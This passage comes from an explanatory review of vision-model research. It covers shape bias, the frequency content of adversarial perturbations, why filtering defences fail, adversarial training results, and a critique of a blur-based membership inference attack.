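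To imitate low contrast sensitivity, they took the Fourier transform of each picture and deleted every wave weaker than a set fraction of the strongest one. They lowered this fraction as the simulated child grew older. Unlike blur, this method removes weak waves at any frequency, including coarse ones, and keeps strong waves even if they are fine. For colour, they mixed each picture with its greyscale version and gradually increased the share of colour.

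ResNet-50s trained in the ordinary way on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million pictures in 565 categories, had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. A fast version of a training schedule that presented altered pictures in a set order raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. An intermediate version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the slowest version reached 0.90, within the human range. Presenting the same kinds of altered pictures in random order produced a weaker shape bias.

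Contrast affected shape bias much more than blur did. In the intermediate version, all three changes together gave a shape bias of 0.85. The contrast schedule alone gave 0.73, blur alone 0.41, and blur with colour 0.44. Removing fine detail early in training therefore did little by itself to make a network prefer shape. Lu and colleagues explain that strong coarse waves carry an object's main structure, whereas weak ones add little beyond uniform texture.

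The schedule also improved results on a test that does not depend on style transfer. In pictures where the elements of a scene form an abstract shape, the slowest version, retrained on ImageNet, identified the shape 36.2% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 did so 8.7% of the time, and a network trained on stylized pictures 14.3%. This makes it less likely that the schedule's gains come only from a quirk of the conflict pictures.

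Networks trained on the intermediate schedule were also more robust. They were about twice as accurate as ordinary networks under high levels of noise, blur and simulated bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on low-quality pictures, such as heavily compressed ones. Under the strongest projected gradient descent attack in the study, their accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for ordinary networks. Lu and colleagues also report improvements against "black-box attacks", but these attacks add random noise to the picture, so the improvements are much weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker.

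### Language supervision

CLIP and SigLIP did well in the shuffling and anagram tests, which suggests that captions may encourage models to use whole shapes. But both also trained on far more pictures than an ordinary ImageNet network. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) added language to ordinary training without adding pictures.

Their explicit method uses a language model to convert a description of each class into a list of numbers. For each batch of pictures, it measures how similar the image network's representations are to one another and how similar the corresponding descriptions are to one another, then adds the mean squared difference between these similarities to the training loss. If the descriptions of cats and dogs are similar, the network learns to represent their pictures similarly. The language model is needed only during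 training. The implicit method instead places a block from a language model, with its weights fixed, between the image network and its final classification step.

Both methods moved the networks' answers on conflict pictures from texture towards shape. They also raised ordinary accuracy on TinyImageNet, from 58.7% to 65.6% with the explicit method and to 60.0% with the implicit one. Under projected gradient descent attacks on CIFAR-10, the explicit method did better than ordinary training at every strength, while the implicit method did worse against weak attacks and better against strong ones. Gowda and colleagues attribute this to more abstract features, but their attack took only ten steps, and the added language block may instead have made effective perturbations harder to find.

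### Does a higher shape bias cause robustness?

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that shape-based recognition makes networks robust because noise, rain and snow distort textures more easily than shapes. Their results on ImageNet-C only partly support this. The table shows error scores for ResNet-50s (lower is better).

| Training pictures | Average over 15 types of damage | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | JPEG compression |
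|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| Both | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 69.7 |

The network trained only on stylized pictures had a shape bias of 81%, but its average error was slightly higher than the ordinary network's. It did better with noise and much worse with blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings added too much high-frequency detail and that the network relied on sharp edges. Part of its error also reflects its lower accuracy on undamaged pictures, which was 60.2% compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Training on both stylized and ordinary pictures worked best, but it also gave the network more varied examples, which could itself improve robustness. Burgert and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mummadi and colleagues that found stylized training may improve robustness independently of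 shape bias.

*The Shape of Events* reports a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. A ResNet-34 that learned partly from a network trained on event-camera pictures had a higher shape bias than an ordinary network. It also better resisted high-frequency noise and adversarial perturbations of up to 1/255, the largest size tested. But it lost more accuracy when heavy pixelation broke up the edges, as one would expect of a network that depends on contours.

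Across the 86 models in the anagram study, robustness to noise correlated more strongly with the anagram score (0.81), which measures the ability to use the arrangement of parts, than with shape bias (0.62). Neither correlation establishes a cause, because the models also differ in size, design and training data. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) likewise found that measuring cues separately predicted average robustness well, while results on its conflict pictures could not predict how networks respond to high-pass filtering.

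The developmental schedule comes closest to an experimental test, since it raised shape bias and robustness in the same network design. When Lu and colleagues tested its parts separately, the contrast schedule contributed most to both. Shape bias could have caused the robustness, but training without weak waves could also have produced each of them independently. Comparing the robustness of networks trained on the ordered and shuffled schedules would help to separate these explanations, because these networks are trained on the same kinds of altered pictures but differ in shape bias.

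## High-frequency reliance and adversarial robustness

A common explanation of adversarial perturbations is that attackers exploit networks' dependence on fine detail. This explanation combines several claims: adversarial perturbations are mostly high-frequency, robust networks use lower frequencies than ordinary ones, shifting a network towards low frequencies makes it robust, and filtering out fine detail removes the attack. Researchers often cite evidence for one claim in support of another. There is fairly good evidence that robust networks respond less to fine detail, but much less evidence that this makes them robust.

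### The spectrum of adversarial perturbations

Yin and colleagues attacked test images with projected gradient descent and averaged the Fourier amplitudes of the successful perturbations. Perturbations against an ordinary network were spread about evenly over all frequencies. Yin and colleagues call them high-frequency only in comparison with photographs, whose power falls steeply as frequency rises. When the network was adversarially trained, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, with a spectrum similar to that of photographs.

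White noise has an even spectrum, but most of its power is still in fine detail because there are many more fine waves than coarse ones. In a 32×32 image, half of its power is above 0.40 cycles per pixel, or about 13 cycles per image.

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, measured the same halfway point for adversarial perturbations. It was 0.44 cycles per pixel for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, and 0.32 for an ordinary VGG-19 trained on greyscale TinyImageNet images. The ResNet's perturbations were therefore slightly finer than white noise and the VGG's were coarser, though both were much finer than photographs. The networks differed in design and training data, so either could explain the difference.

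### Attacks restricted to one band

An attacker who can use any frequency will choose the most effective ones, but attacks at other frequencies may work almost as well. Wani, Suglia and colleagues tested this in *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model that answers questions about pictures. They used projected gradient descent with a limit of 8/255 and, after each step, removed the part of the perturbation outside a chosen band. On 400 samples, the attack succeeded 81.25% of the time with all frequencies, 82.25% with only high frequencies and 79% with only low frequencies. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the three results are practically the same.

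Wani and colleagues also report that adding random noise to any one band changed about half of the model's answers. This is surprisingly high, since rotating the picture changed only 12% of answers. The targeted attacks are better evidence that the model is vulnerable at both low and high frequencies.

Shao and colleagues cite earlier studies that found successful perturbations confined to low frequencies, or to frequencies that depended on the dataset. Finding that an attack's perturbations are mostly high-frequency therefore does not show that the network is safe from other perturbations.

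In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the attacker sees only a model's answers. At each step, the attack tries several small frequency changes and keeps the one that moves the answer furthest in the desired direction. The useful frequency band differed between tasks. High-frequency changes could make five vision-language models judge generated pictures to be real, while middle-frequency changes made their captions less detailed.

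Network design may also matter. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked images in the usual way and then applied low-pass filters with different cutoffs. With a low cutoff, convolutional networks were about equally accurate on attacked and unattacked CIFAR-10 images. As the filter let through more detail, accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, while accuracy on the unattacked images kept rising. The harmful part of the perturbation was therefore mostly in the middle and high frequencies.

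For vision transformers, accuracy on the attacked images was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower when only low frequencies remained. Chen and colleagues conclude that the effective frequencies are middle and high for convolutional networks but low and middle for transformers. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and with four attack methods.

To avoid testing networks on images with a missing band, Chen and colleagues also replaced some of each original image's frequencies with those from its attacked version. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell gradually as they replaced more frequencies, so the perturbation's effect did not depend on a single narrow band. Like the filtering test, this test used perturbations computed for the whole image, so it doesn't measure how well an attack designed for one band would work.

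### What adversarial training changes

Because small perturbations can reverse a photograph's weak fine waves, a network trained on perturbed images should learn to use coarser patterns. The Fourier heat maps of Yin and colleagues support this. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors caused by added fine waves, and training with random pixel noise had a similar effect. Both methods made the network slightly more vulnerable at the lowest frequencies.

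A test with filtered noise showed this trade-off more clearly. Yin and colleagues adjusted the noise to change a typical pixel by about a quarter of the full brightness range at every frequency. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two when the noise contained only waves of at most one cycle in each direction, but far more when the noise was high-frequency.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared how accurately normally and adversarially trained networks classified filtered photographs from Caltech-256, a dataset with 257 categories. They started with ResNet-18 networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on Caltech-256, either normally or adversarially. They tested each network only on images that it had classified correctly before filtering.

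| Network | Low-pass images | High-pass images | Images with random waves removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.8% | 16.5% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary, training stopped early | 14.5% | 17.6% | 62.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 71.1% | 3.6% | 73.4% |

Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, and the network whose training stopped early is a control for this effect. Its accuracy on unfiltered images was only 69.0%, compared with 83.3% for the fully trained one, and it still did badly on low-pass images. Lower ordinary accuracy alone therefore cannot explain the adversarially trained network's result. The adversarially trained network was also no better than the ordinary one when random waves were missing, so it hadn't simply become more tolerant of incomplete images.

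These results show a large shift in sensitivity and probably in reliance too, though the ordinary network may have failed on low-pass images partly because they differed from its training images.

A comparison with the monkey visual system is consistent with these findings. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* used small striped patches at ten orientations and ten frequencies to measure which spatial frequencies most excited a network's units. The preferred frequencies of robust networks were closer to those of neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, than the preferred frequencies of non-robust networks were.

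The shift also depends on the type of attack used in training. Zhang and Zhu describe networks trained against attacks that slightly move parts of an image instead of slightly changing pixel values. These networks resisted ordinary pixel attacks no better than standard networks, and maps of the pixels that influenced them most were also closer to those of standard networks. A network that is robust to one kind of change therefore need not have the frequency preferences that come with robustness to another.

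### The cost at low frequencies

Adversarial training can make networks worse at handling ordinary changes to an image. Yin and colleagues cite a 2019 CIFAR-10 result by Ford and colleagues, in which accuracy under the most severe contrast change fell from 85.66% with ordinary training to 55.29% with adversarial training.

Yin and colleagues compared several training methods on the same types of damage. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five strengths of each type of damage. The low-pass network received images containing only waves of up to 7 cycles per image in each direction. AutoAugment trains a network on a learned mixture of image transformations. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from this mixture to keep the test fair.

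| Test images | Ordinary | Random noise in training | Adversarial training | Low-pass input | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 91.6% | 70.7% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
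| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 94.6% |

Training with noise, adversarial training and low-pass filtering all improved accuracy under noise, blur and pixelation, but reduced it under fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues explain this by the frequencies each corruption affects. Noise and blur mainly affect fine detail relative to its normal strength, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect coarse structure, so a network biased towards coarse structure copes better with noise and blur but worse with fog and contrast changes.

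Gavrikov and Keuper found that adversarially trained networks do poorly on low-contrast images, even without added noise. The frequency account fits this finding, but another explanation fits it equally well. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore patterns weak enough for an attacker to erase, so the network may stop responding to faint edges whatever their frequency. For example, if brightness changes by 0.6 at the edge of an object, reducing contrast to a tenth leaves a change of 0.06. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 could erase that edge completely by changing both sides.

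AutoAugment improved accuracy on every type of damage in the table except pixelation, so a network can get better at handling noise and blur without getting worse on fog and contrast. But these tests measure resistance to accidental damage, and a network that does well on them can still be easy to attack.

### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If frequency alone explained these results, training on low-frequency noise should protect a network against low-frequency damage. Yin and colleagues tested this prediction by training a network with "fog noise", random noise as strong as fog at each frequency.

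| Fog strength | Ordinary training | Training with fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

The training reduced accuracy at every strength, even though heat maps showed that the network had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not coarse structure, because most of a photograph's power is at low frequencies.

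The result may also arise because an average spectrum leaves out phase. Fog noise matches real fog in the strength of each wave, but its phases are random, so it creates blotches that vary from image to image. Real fog lightens a scene and reduces its contrast more consistently. A network that learns to ignore random blotches may also ignore the faint coarse differences still visible in fog. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against predicting robustness from the spectrum of a disturbance alone.

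### Networks guided by brain activity

Li and colleagues argue that a preference for low frequencies partly causes robustness. They studied two image classifiers that were also trained to be more like animal visual systems. A ResNet-18 learned to treat pairs of images as similar if they produced similar activity in mouse V1, and a VGG-19 learned to predict the responses of neurons in monkey V1.

Li and colleagues measured robustness as the perturbation limit at which an attack succeeded on half of the images. They also made hybrid images from the low frequencies of one picture and the high frequencies of another, and varied the cutoff between them to find where the network chose the two pictures' classes equally often. A lower cutoff means that the network needs less of the spectrum from the low-frequency picture to choose its class. The table converts the frequencies to cycles per image.

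| Network | Limit for 50% attack success | Frequency below which half the perturbation's power lies | Hybrid cutoff with equal choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.25/255 | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-18, guided by mouse V1 | 2.89/255 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| VGG-19, ordinary | 1.84/255 | 20.2 | 13.6 |
| VGG-19, guided by monkey V1 | 2.46/255 | 19.6 | 12.0 |

The ResNet became more robust and shifted clearly towards low frequencies on both measures. The VGG also became about a third more robust, but the spectrum of its perturbations hardly changed and its hybrid cutoff fell only slightly, so a shift in frequency is a less convincing explanation for its gain. Both guided networks were still far from robust by the usual standard, because attacks fooled them on half of the images with perturbations well under half the common limit of 8/255.

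Li and colleagues compared 17 networks trained on colour CIFAR-10 images. Six were ordinary networks, seven were trained to resist attacks, and two were trained to resist accidental damage. The other two applied a fixed processing step before a ResNet-18. One step blurred the image, and the other kept only the patterns that vary most across the training images, which are mostly coarse. The perturbations that fooled each robust network were lower in frequency than those that fooled the ordinary ones. Networks fooled by lower-frequency perturbations also generally took larger perturbations to fool.

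The networks with blurred or simplified inputs are the most informative because the researchers changed the available frequencies directly. The reasoning is that photographs vary most at low frequencies, so an image should be further from a decision boundary in those directions. But Shao and colleagues point out that a fixed filter also changes the gradients that both training and attacks use. This makes it hard to tell whether the network has learned more robust features or the filter has only smoothed its response.

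### Training on blurred images

People see much of the world slightly blurred, especially away from the centre of their gaze, but most training datasets contain sharp photographs. Jang and Tong (2024) therefore suspected that sharp training images made networks depend too much on fine detail. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, they trained eight convolutional designs with some of the images blurred, which avoids adding a permanent filter to the network.

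In the strong version of Jang and Tong's blur training, each image had an equal chance of a Gaussian blur with σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels, so four fifths of the images were blurred. The weak version used blur less often. Jang and Tong then showed each network striped patterns and recorded which frequency produced the strongest response from each unit. Ordinary networks responded most strongly to the highest frequencies, networks with weak blur training to intermediate ones, and networks with strong blur training to the lowest.

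Blur training also strengthened shape bias and improved accuracy on most types of image damage in ImageNet-C. The improvement on noisy images is more informative than the improvement on blurred ones, because the networks had not trained on noisy images. Networks trained with strong blur predicted activity in the early visual areas of people and monkeys better than ordinary networks did.

These results show that blur training changes frequency preferences and can help networks tolerate unfamiliar damage. Random noise is a much weaker test than an adversarial perturbation of the same size, because it isn't chosen to target the directions in which the network is most vulnerable. The developmental visual diet had similar benefits under accidental damage, but blur contributed much less to its effect on shape bias than reduced contrast did. If a mixed training schedule improves robustness, that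 therefore doesn't show that lower frequencies are responsible.

### Frequency preferences in brain-guided networks

Shao and colleagues separated correlation from cause more directly. They started with ResNet-18 networks trained in an earlier experiment to classify 50 ImageNet categories while matching human brain activity. Each network matched activity in one of seven areas along the ventral visual stream, the pathway that people use to recognize objects. Networks matched to later areas were generally more robust than networks matched to earlier ones. Networks trained to match random signals, or brain responses to the wrong images, did not gain the same robustness.

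Shao and colleagues attacked all the networks and measured the share of the perturbations' power in each frequency band. They then used rank correlation to compare the change in each share with the gain in robustness, both relative to a network without guidance. Rank correlation is 1 if the networks are in the same order on both measures and −1 if the orders are opposite.

| Band, cycles per image | Correlation with robustness gain |
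|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlation was strongest between 28 and 56 cycles per image, the band that people use most to recognize objects. More robust networks were also more sensitive to the lowest frequencies and less sensitive to the highest. However, the correlation was negative between 7 and 14 cycles per image, which complicates the idea that lower frequencies are always better.

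These correlations are strong but come from only ten networks, seven of which used neighbouring areas of the same pathway. The bands' shares are also not independent, because they always add up to 100%. If guidance reduces the share in the top band, the share in at least one other band must rise, even if the network's absolute sensitivity there stays the same. A correlation of 0.98 therefore cannot show that relying more on the middle band made the networks robust.

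### Forcing a change in frequency preference

To test for a causal effect, Shao and colleagues trained new ResNet-18 networks without brain data. They steered each network towards a chosen frequency band by phase-scrambling the training images while leaving that band intact. One group of networks trained on images that kept the band around 28 to 56 cycles intact, and another on images that kept only the frequencies below about 3.5 cycles intact.

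Two further groups kept broader ranges of low frequencies intact. Shao and colleagues used blur profiles to decide how much to scramble each frequency, but did not blur the images. One group used the profile of a Gaussian blur with σ = 1.5 pixels, the setting that had worked best for Li and colleagues. The other used a mixture of blur profiles with the same probabilities as in Jang and Tong's training. The weak version of this mixture altered about 31% of the images, and the strong version altered 80%.

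They trained five networks for each setting and attacked 2,500 unaltered test images with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 7/255. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength.

| Altered training images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Only the band around 28 to 56 cycles intact | Clearly lower, and lowest with more altered images |
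| Only frequencies below about 3.5 cycles intact | Similar or slightly higher |
| Broad range of low frequencies intact | Similar or slightly higher |
| A mixture of images with one of the two narrow bands intact | Lower |
| Only the band around 28 to 56 cycles scrambled | Lower |
| Only frequencies below about 3.5 cycles scrambled | Lower still |

The training moved the networks' sensitivity towards the intended bands, so a failed manipulation does not explain the poor results in the middle band. Brain-guided networks with more middle-band sensitivity were more robust, but robustness fell when the researchers imposed that sensitivity. Combining the two narrow bands produced a sensitivity profile closer to that of the brain-guided networks but still lowered robustness.

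Training networks to favour low frequencies improved robustness slightly at best. Shao and colleagues describe these networks as comparable to ordinarily trained ones or slightly better in their results, but as comparable or worse in their description of the methods. Either way, the networks shifted further towards low frequencies than the brain-guided ones did but gained less robustness. When Shao and colleagues filtered the training images instead of scrambling them, even a low-frequency bias brought no gain.

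One reason may be that networks sensitive to the same frequency band can use different patterns within it. In the middle band, for example, a network could learn the stable outline of an object or a faint texture that an attacker can easily reverse. Greater sensitivity to the whole band could increase the influence of both. Brain guidance may favour the stable patterns, which happen to be concentrated in certain bands.

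Shao and colleagues looked for evidence of this in how the networks organize images. Using 1,000 photographs, they measured how closely the similarities between images inside each network matched the similarities in the brain activity those images produced in a person. The imposed frequency biases did little to improve the match, apart from modest gains in two early visual areas for one of the low-frequency groups. Shao and colleagues suggest that robustness comes from how a network separates whole categories, and that frequency preferences are a by-product. Their data are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment tests the frequency explanation much more directly.

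The experiment has limits too. Scrambled images are noisy and unnatural, which could interfere with learning in the middle band. Shao and colleagues also biased each network as a whole, whereas neurons in the same area of the brain prefer different frequencies. Building this variety into the network might give better results.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, provide another case in which low sensitivity to high frequencies is not enough for strong robustness. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise. Like adversarially trained networks, the classifier had low sensitivity to high frequencies. It resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one.

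### Why filtering the input fails

If an attack relies on fine detail, filtering out that detail should restore the correct answer. Filtering does weaken perturbations that an attacker computed without accounting for the filter, as in the tests where it restored convolutional networks' accuracy to about 40%. Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering can therefore reduce vulnerability, but their attacks targeted the networks without the filter.

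The linear classifier used earlier, whose score is the coarse content of an image plus 4 times the fine content, shows how misleading this can be. The most damaging perturbation of length 1 has a coarse part of 0.24 and a fine part of 0.97, and changes the score by 4.12. Filtering out all the fine content reduces this change to 0.24, so the attack appears 17 times weaker. But an attacker who knows about the filter can put the whole perturbation into the coarse part and change the score by 1, about four times as much as the original perturbation does after filtering.

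The same reasoning applies to neural networks. Let L be a symmetric filter, such as a Gaussian blur, and let f be the network behind it, so that the complete system computes f(Lx) for an image x. If J is the loss as a function of the filtered image, the gradient that the attacker needs is

∇ₓ J(Lx) = L · ∇J(Lx),

where the gradient on the right is taken with respect to the filtered image. The filter removes the same frequencies from the gradient as from the image. An attacker who includes the filter in the calculation therefore automatically gets a perturbation made of frequencies that pass through it.

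A filter can still provide some protection. In the linear example, the best attack on the filtered classifier is weaker than the best attack on the original. But the Fourier heat maps show that ordinary networks are vulnerable at all but the very lowest frequencies, so removing fine detail leaves many frequencies that an attacker can use. Removing more detail also lowers accuracy on clean images.

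JPEG compression, another unsuccessful defence, appears harder to attack because it rounds numbers. A very small change to the image usually leaves the rounded numbers unchanged, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can instead calculate the perturbation with a smooth approximation of the rounding, then check the result with real compression. JPEG also preserves low frequencies relatively well, so perturbations at those frequencies can survive it.

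Rounding can enlarge a perturbation. If JPEG stores a coefficient in steps of 10, a value of 14 becomes 10 and a value of 16 becomes 20, so a change of 2 before compression becomes a change of 10. Other cases, in which rounding removes a change completely, balance these, but an attacker can look for the harmful ones.

### Filtering inside the network

*BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2019) applies the filter at the network's first layer instead of to the image. Raju and Lipasti wanted to protect a small traffic-sign classifier against black and white stickers that made it misclassify stop signs. The stickers cover a limited area but are clearly visible, and they contain both coarse and fine patterns. Raju and Lipasti computed them for the unprotected classifier and tested them on 40 images of stop signs.

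| Filter | Correct on unaltered signs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| 3×3 blur of the image | 100% | 87.5% |
| 5×5 blur of the image | 100% | 67.5% |
| 3×3 blur after the first layer | 100% | 65% |
| 5×5 blur after the first layer | 87.5% | 17.5% |

Applying the small blur to the image prevented only one of the 36 successful attacks. Blurring after the first layer worked better because the stickers caused isolated spikes in the activations there, which averaging with neighbouring values reduced. The stronger internal blur also caused errors on unaltered signs.

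Raju and Lipasti therefore trained other versions of the network to produce smooth activations without a fixed filter. The method that held up best against an attack designed to defeat it penalized differences between neighbouring activations and kept the attack's success rate to 20%. But when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255, ordinary projected gradient descent broke all the defences. The method depended on the sticker affecting only a small area, so it offered no general protection.

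### What anti-aliasing adds

Aliasing gives fine perturbations another way to affect a network. Suppose an attacker changes a row of pixels by the following numbers of brightness steps:

+8 −8 +8 −8 +8 −8

If a network keeps every second value without averaging first, the alternating changes become +8 +8 +8. This turns the finest possible pattern into the coarsest, an even brightening. Anti-aliasing prevents this by averaging neighbouring values first. With weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the changes in the middle of the row cancel exactly.

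Anti-aliasing protects the network only against perturbations that depend on aliasing. An attacker can instead brighten every pixel by 8 steps, a change that averaging leaves intact, so anti-aliasing can't make the remaining low-frequency features robust.

Blurring the input once doesn't prevent all aliasing. A network's activation functions bend or cut off signals, which creates new fine detail even from a smooth input. The network may then alias this detail when it next reduces the resolution. Wani and colleagues also cite studies in which cutting an image into patches caused aliasing in vision transformers and made them more sensitive to changes in frequency. Anti-aliasing is needed wherever the network samples a signal, and even then it works best alongside adversarial training.

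### The most effective defence in 2026

Adversarial training remains the basis of the most robust classifiers on standard tests. Huang and colleagues trained networks on attacked images and used diffusion models to generate additional training images. They also trained the classifier to represent each attacked image in a way similar to the diffusion model's internal activations.

The table gives their most robust result on each dataset. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong methods, with a limit of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

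| Dataset | Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/2 | 70.0% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 76.3% | 56.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network used 50 million generated images. Most of its robustness came from adversarial training with these images, which reached 71.3% without guidance from diffusion activations. In a smaller convolutional network, adversarial training without generated images or guidance reached 55.3%. More training data and better guidance have raised robustness considerably without a filter that removes fine detail.

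Even so, attacks too small for most people to notice cause the best CIFAR-10 network in this study to misclassify 28% of images, compared with 5% without an attack. The ImageNet network loses about 20 percentage points of accuracy at half the perturbation limit. These networks probably depend less on fine detail than ordinary ones do, but attacks can still exploit the features they use.

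## Whether sensitivity to detail reveals training images

Some researchers have also concluded from classifiers' sensitivity to fine detail that blurring a picture can show whether a classifier trained on it. This would be a form of membership inference, the attempt to identify a model's training images, called members, from its outputs. Membership alone can reveal private information. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' scans, for example, anyone who learned that a scan was in the training set would also learn that the person scanned was a patient there.

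### Measuring membership inference

The simplest attack uses a confidence threshold. The attacker submits an image, reads the probability that the model assigns to its answer, and calls the image a member of the training set if this confidence is above a chosen value. This works when a model overfits, meaning it fits its training images much better than new ones. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) found that overfitting is enough to make popular learning methods vulnerable.

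Studies often summarize an attack by its AUC, the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The AUC is an average over all images, so a serious leak may barely change it. Suppose an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members identifies ten members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Those ten people are exposed, but the attack's overall accuracy is only about 50.25%.

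*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) recommends measuring an attack's true-positive rate, the share of members it finds, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly labels as members. It has to be low because members are usually rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 people are members, an attack that finds 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% correctly identifies 100 members and wrongly labels 99 non-members as members.

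Carlini and colleagues also developed the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which allows for the fact that some images are easy to classify even if the model has never seen them. The attacker trains many models similar to the target, half of them with the image in question and half without it. For each model, the attacker converts the confidence p in the correct class to

φ(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

and fits one normal curve to the values from each half. The attacker then compares how likely the target model's own value is under the two curves. If the curves have averages of 7 and 3 and both have a standard deviation of 1, a value of 6.5 is about 400 times more likely for a member.

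LiRA can require training hundreds of models, so researchers have looked for attacks that need no training. One common target is a model produced by federated learning, in which several participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server repeatedly averages the copies. Participants never share their images, but the final model still depends on those images.

### The argument from fine detail

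Networks tend to learn fine detail late in training, when accuracy on new images has almost stopped improving. The argument for a blur-based attack is that what a network learns at this stage helps mainly with its own training images, so it depends on fine detail more for those images than for others. Blurring an image should therefore lower the network's confidence more if the image was in the training set.

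Networks plausibly learn fine detail late in training, although spectral bias, which researchers often cite as the reason, concerns how quickly a network's output changes with its input, not how quickly brightness changes across an image. It is less plausible that detail learned late is specific to the training images. A network may learn fur late because fur is faint in photographs, but cats outside the training set have fur too.

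Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *Res-MIA*, turned the argument into an attack in January 2026. They halve a 32-pixel-wide image five times, to widths of 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 pixel, averaging neighbouring pixels each time. They enlarge each result to the original size by repeating pixels and submit it to the model. If c₀ is the model's confidence in its answer for the original image and c₁ to c₅ are its confidences in that same answer for the altered images, the decay score for K steps is

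S = (1/K) · [(c₀ − c₁) + (c₁ − c₂) + … + (c_{K−1} − c_K)].

A high score counts as evidence of membership.

The attacked model was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by federated learning, with ten participants who each had 5,000 images. Its test accuracy was about 85%. On 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the decay score had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for a confidence threshold. When each attack correctly identified 80% of the members, the decay score misclassified 19% of non-members as members, and the threshold misclassified 38%. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki concluded that memorized fine detail plays a critical part in the leak.

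### What the decay score measures

The formula does not support this conclusion. Every confidence except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to

S = (c₀ − c_K)/K.

Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki give this shorter form themselves. It shows that the score ignores when the confidence falls, as in these two invented pictures:

| | Original | 16 pixels | 8 pixels | 4 pixels | 2 pixels | 1 pixel | Score |
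|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Picture B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The model's confidence drops for picture A as soon as the finest detail is removed, but stays high for picture B until hardly anything is left. The total drop is 0.90 for both pictures, so both score 0.90/5 = 0.18. A score meant to detect dependence on fine detail should differ between the two.

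A threshold attack already uses the first confidence, so any improvement over that attack must come from the last one. After five halvings, the image is a uniform patch of the picture's average colour, so two pictures with the same average colour and predicted class have the same last confidence, whether or not they are members. Subtracting the last confidence could still help a little by correcting for pictures that are easy to classify, but this would be an effect of colour, not fine detail. For instance, if a network classifies any plain blue patch as an aeroplane, high confidence in a blue picture of an aeroplane is weaker evidence of membership.

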